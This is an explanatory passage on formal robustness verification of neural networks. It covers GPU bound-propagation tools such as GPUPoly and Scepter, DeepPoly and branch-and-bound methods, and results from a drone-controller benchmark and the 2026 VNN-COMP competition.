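auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, stores convolutional coefficients as patches. The compiler Neuton, which *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* introduced, has a more general format that divides a large coefficient table into rectangular blocks. A "stencil" block holds shared filter weights, a "window" block holds separate coefficients for each position, and a "diagonal" block holds the slopes of a ReLU layer. Other blocks are dense or contain repeated values. In the one-dimensional example, a table for all 20 neurons would have 400 entries, but Neuton can store the coefficients between the layers as 11 numbers, three for each convolution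 and five for the ReLUs.

None of these formats helps with a fully connected layer, where each neuron's window is the entire previous layer, so GPUPoly uses dense matrix multiplication there. The coefficients stay dense when the analysis expresses the layer in terms of earlier layers, because each of its neurons depends on every neuron in them. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, has 13.6 million ReLU neurons, but only two fully connected ReLU layers of 4,096 neurons each. Expressing one of these layers in terms of the 3.2 million neurons in the first convolutional layer takes 13 billion coefficients, or 53 gigabytes, for the lower bounds alone. An analyzer therefore has to process such a layer a few neurons at a time.

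Dense layers also take far longer to analyze. In the Scepter experiments, DeepPoly took 6.3 milliseconds per image on a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 6,144 neurons, but only 0.76 milliseconds on a convolutional network with 7,144 neurons at the same perturbation size.

### Skipping stable neurons

Like Luna, GPUPoly saves further time by running interval analysis first and back-substituting only for neurons that are still unstable. It rechecks these neurons as it goes back through the layers and drops each one once its range no longer contains zero. The final bounds are the same as DeepPoly's.

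How much this saves depends mostly on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues tested residual networks on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, leaving out those that a network misclassified. For comparison, they ran CROWN-IBP, which bounds hidden neurons using interval arithmetic.

| Network | Neurons | Training | Change per color value | CROWN-IBP, proved | GPUPoly, proved | GPUPoly, median time |
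|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 0 of 768 | 651 of 768 (85%) | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 0 of 823 | 648 of 823 (79%) | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 138 of 372 | 268 of 372 (72%) | 0.017 s |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 126 of 356 | 229 of 356 (64%) | 0.035 s |

The two ResNet18 networks have the same number of neurons, but GPUPoly was over 20,000 times faster on the one trained with DiffAI, even though each color value could change 16 times as much. DiffAI training leaves few neurons unstable, so GPUPoly can usually stop early. When it can't, an image may take orders of magnitude longer than the median. According to the conference poster by Serre, Müller and colleagues, GPUPoly gains nothing from stopping early on adversarially trained networks.

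The fast results come from inaccurate networks. ResNet34 classified only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its certified accuracy is 23%.

Like DeepZ, GPUPoly guards against rounding errors by storing each coefficient as an interval and rounding outward. It also accounts for how the order of additions can change a network's sums. These precautions double the memory it needs and more than double the number of operations.

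### Scepter's two stages

Before each multiplication in an analysis, Neuton uses the CPU to determine which blocks meet and what type of block the result will be, while the GPU waits. It repeats this work for each new image, although the results are the same.

In the one-dimensional example, multiplying a stencil block of width 3 by a diagonal block gives a window block of width 3, and multiplying that by the other stencil gives a window block of width 5, whatever the weights or the image. Scepter therefore goes through the whole analysis once per architecture, using only the positions, sizes and types of the blocks. It records the arithmetic each step will need, producing a program that can analyze different images, perturbation sizes and weights. ELINA, by contrast, has to update its blocks of program variables during the analysis, because they depend on the constraints it finds.

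One obstacle was that Neuton chooses which terms to substitute next by checking which coefficients are nonzero, which requires knowing their values. Scepter follows the network's connections instead. It may substitute some terms unnecessarily, but these have coefficient zero and don't affect the result. Singh and colleagues prove that Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program in exact arithmetic. The proof does not cover rounding, which can differ between the two.

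BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly, skips stable neurons much as GPUPoly does. Which neurons are stable changes from image to image, so Scepter selects the neurons to process while the analysis runs. It then processes them in groups of a fixed size, repeating a neuron to fill the last group if necessary.

To save memory, Scepter can divide a layer's neurons into groups, keep only the final bounds for each group, and discard the large coefficient arrays before starting the next. Its peak memory use was on average 2.6 times lower than Neuton's.

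For DeepPoly, Scepter cut the GPU's idle time by a factor of 128 compared with Neuton, but data-copying time by only 2.3. Most of the idle time therefore seems to have come from the CPU's decisions. In a test on ten networks, separating the two stages made DeepPoly 10.6 times faster, and a standard tensor compiler then made it another 1.8 times faster. The same compiler made every analysis at least 2.2 times slower when applied to Neuton's original program, because it could not follow the decisions mixed in with the arithmetic.

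### Results on 44 networks

Singh and colleagues ran eight analyses on 44 networks, the smallest with 110 neurons and the largest with 13.6 million. They used a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, stopped each run after 1,000 seconds, and compared Scepter with five earlier GPU tools. Earlier tools could already complete three of the analyses on VGG-16, namely intervals, CROWN-IBP and ZID (a mixture of DeepZ, intervals and DeepPoly). The table shows the largest network on which each of the other five analyses finished.

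| Analysis | With Scepter | With earlier tools | Increase in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | VGG-16, 13.6 million | ResNet34, 968,000 | 14 times |
| BoxPoly | VGG-16, 13.6 million | ResNet50, 2.94 million | 4.6 times |
| SkipPoly | VGG-16, 13.6 million | Convolutional, 89,000 | 153 times |
| ReuseCert | ResNet50, 2.94 million | ResNet34, 968,000 | 3 times |
| DeepZ | ResNet18, 558,000 | Residual, 72,000 | 7.8 times |

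The factor of 153 for SkipPoly is weak evidence of general progress, because Neuton was the only earlier tool that could run this analysis. Four earlier tools could run DeepPoly, including GPUPoly and auto_LiRPA. On networks that both Scepter and the tool being compared completed, Scepter was on average 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly and 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. Its smallest lead over GPUPoly, a factor of 1.4, was on the fully connected network with 6,144 neurons, which has no windows to exploit.

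These are Scepter's times per image on the largest networks:

| Network | Neurons | Intervals | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, DiffAI | 558,000 | 0.08 s | 21 s | 8 s |
| ResNet34, DiffAI | 968,000 | 0.12 s | not completed | 45 s |
| ResNet50, adversarial | 2.94 million | 0.13 s | not completed | 190 s |
| VGG-16 | 13.6 million | 2.4 s | not completed | 909 s |

On VGG-16, DeepPoly came close to the time limit and took about 380 times as long as intervals. DeepZ was several times faster than DeepPoly on large convolutional networks in the original experiments of 2018 and 2019, but here DeepPoly is faster. This is probably because the new formats make good use of DeepPoly's windows, while DeepZ must still track the noise symbols of all earlier unstable neurons.

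### Completed or certified

An analysis counts as completed in these comparisons if it returns bounds, even if they are too loose to prove anything. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter certifies both ResNet50 and VGG-16, while α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on one and out of time on the other. But for these networks they report running times, not the share of images proved robust.

The perturbations were also very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, each color value could change by up to 0.00004 on ResNet50 and 0.000075 on VGG-16. Ordinary image files store colors in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so these limits are roughly 1/98 and 1/52 of a step, and the region around an image contains no other image that such a file could store. For ResNet34 the limit was 0.001, about a quarter of a step.

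GPUPoly's results are better evidence than Scepter's of what DeepPoly can prove on large networks. On ResNet34, GPUPoly certified 64% of the correctly classified images for changes of 8/255, 31 times as large as those in the Scepter test. Scepter should certify about as many under the same conditions, because it also computes DeepPoly's bounds. Its results show that the analysis can run on the two larger networks, but not how often it would succeed for changes as large as 8/255.

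An analyzer can use a faster DeepPoly to gain precision by dividing a problem into many smaller ones, but the speed alone does not tighten the bounds.

### Branch and bound

This strategy is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps splitting the cases it has not yet proved until it proves them all, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

In the running network, DeepPoly narrowly failed to prove the harder property, x11 > x13, which requires an upper bound below 3 on x9. Suppose we split the inputs at x1 = 0. For x1 between −1 and 0, both x3 and x4 range over [−2, 1], and the upper lines of their ReLUs give

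x7 ≤ ⅓·(x3 + 2) + ⅓·(x4 + 2) = ⅔·x1 + 4/3 ≤ 4/3.

For x1 between 0 and 1, both range over [−1, 2], and

x7 ≤ ⅔·(x3 + 1) + ⅔·(x4 + 1) = 4/3·(x1 + 1) ≤ 8/3.

Both bounds are below 3, so one split proves the property. The smaller ranges made each relaxation tight enough that no joint constraint on the two ReLUs was necessary.

The verifier can also split a neuron. If x3 is at most 0, then x5 is 0 and x7 is at most 2. If x3 is at least 0, then x5 equals x3, but the bound on x7 is still 3. The verifier has to split this case again on x4, which gives a bound of 2 in both parts. Splitting neurons takes three cases here, one more than splitting the inputs.

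When a network has many inputs, splitting neurons usually works better than splitting inputs. Halving the range of each of six inputs gives 64 regions, but halving the ranges of all 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image gives 2^3072. Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs for small controllers and neurons for image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe PyRAT as working this way.

α,β-CROWN combines neuron splitting with the linear bounds of CROWN. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower ReLU lines, and the β for multipliers that take the splits into account. Suppose a case assumes that x3 and x4 are both at least 0. Then x7 = x3 + x4 = 2·x1. Back-substitution to the inputs gives a lower bound of −2, because it still considers the whole input square, including points where x1 is negative. Since neither x3 nor x4 is negative in this case, the verifier can use the same kind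 of multipliers as PyRAT does for x5 and x6:

x7 ≥ minimum of (x7 − β1·x3 − β2·x4), for any β1, β2 ≥ 0.

With β1 = β2 = 1 the right-hand side is 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. It also splits nonlinear functions other than ReLU and uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks.

### Eighty properties of a drone controller

Branch and bound repeats the same analysis on the same network thousands or millions of times, which suits Scepter. Singh and colleagues tested this on 80 problems about a neural network that controls a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The task is to prove that the controller is stable, using a second network whose output must keep falling as the drone settles. They split the inputs because there are only six. They ran the same splitting procedure and DeepPoly analysis twice, computing the bounds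 once with Scepter and once with auto_LiRPA.

With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, Scepter solved all 80 problems and auto_LiRPA solved 12. Scepter processed a median of 6.3 million regions per second, about 5.4 times as many as auto_LiRPA. This moderate difference in speed could decide 68 problems because Scepter needed up to 19 seconds, just within the limit, while auto_LiRPA would need 5.4 times as long, or around 100 seconds, for the slowest problems.

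In a second test, on safety certificates for nine control systems, Scepter was 3.4 times as fast as auto_LiRPA but solved only one more of the 36 problems, 33 compared with 32. Both tools solved most problems well within this test's 100-second limit.

### The 2026 competition

The quadrotor problems come from the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, in which all the tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, with no bonus for speed. The organizers scaled the scores so that every benchmark counted equally. A tool that supports few kinds of network therefore ranks low even if it does well on those.

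The four leading tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, all split problems into cases but compute bounds in different ways. NeuralSAT uses a search method from solvers for logical formulas, which use each contradiction they find to guide the rest of the search. Vibecheck, which was new, combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and a GPU-based search. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

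SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how well a verifier can do without splitting. It looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then CROWN with optimized slopes, and gives up if neither proves the property. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools.

The competition also included VGG-16, with 18 problems and an average of 20 minutes for each. In some problems only one pixel can change, while in others all 150,528 color values can. A change to one pixel affects only a few neurons in the early layers, so solving such a problem is weak evidence that a verifier can handle the case where every value can vary.

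Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes existing problems harder by rewriting the network so that stable neurons become unstable. The network still computes the same function, but the verifier has more neurons to relax or split into cases.

Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark on certified training shows how width affects branch and bound. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

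| Data and change per color value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

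At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the normal one but has lower certified accuracy, and the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images. If the verifier had proved all the timed-out images robust, certified accuracy would have been 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the normal one, so these results don't establish which network is more robust. At 8/255, there were few timeouts at either width, probably because training for larger changes leaves fewer unstable neurons to split.
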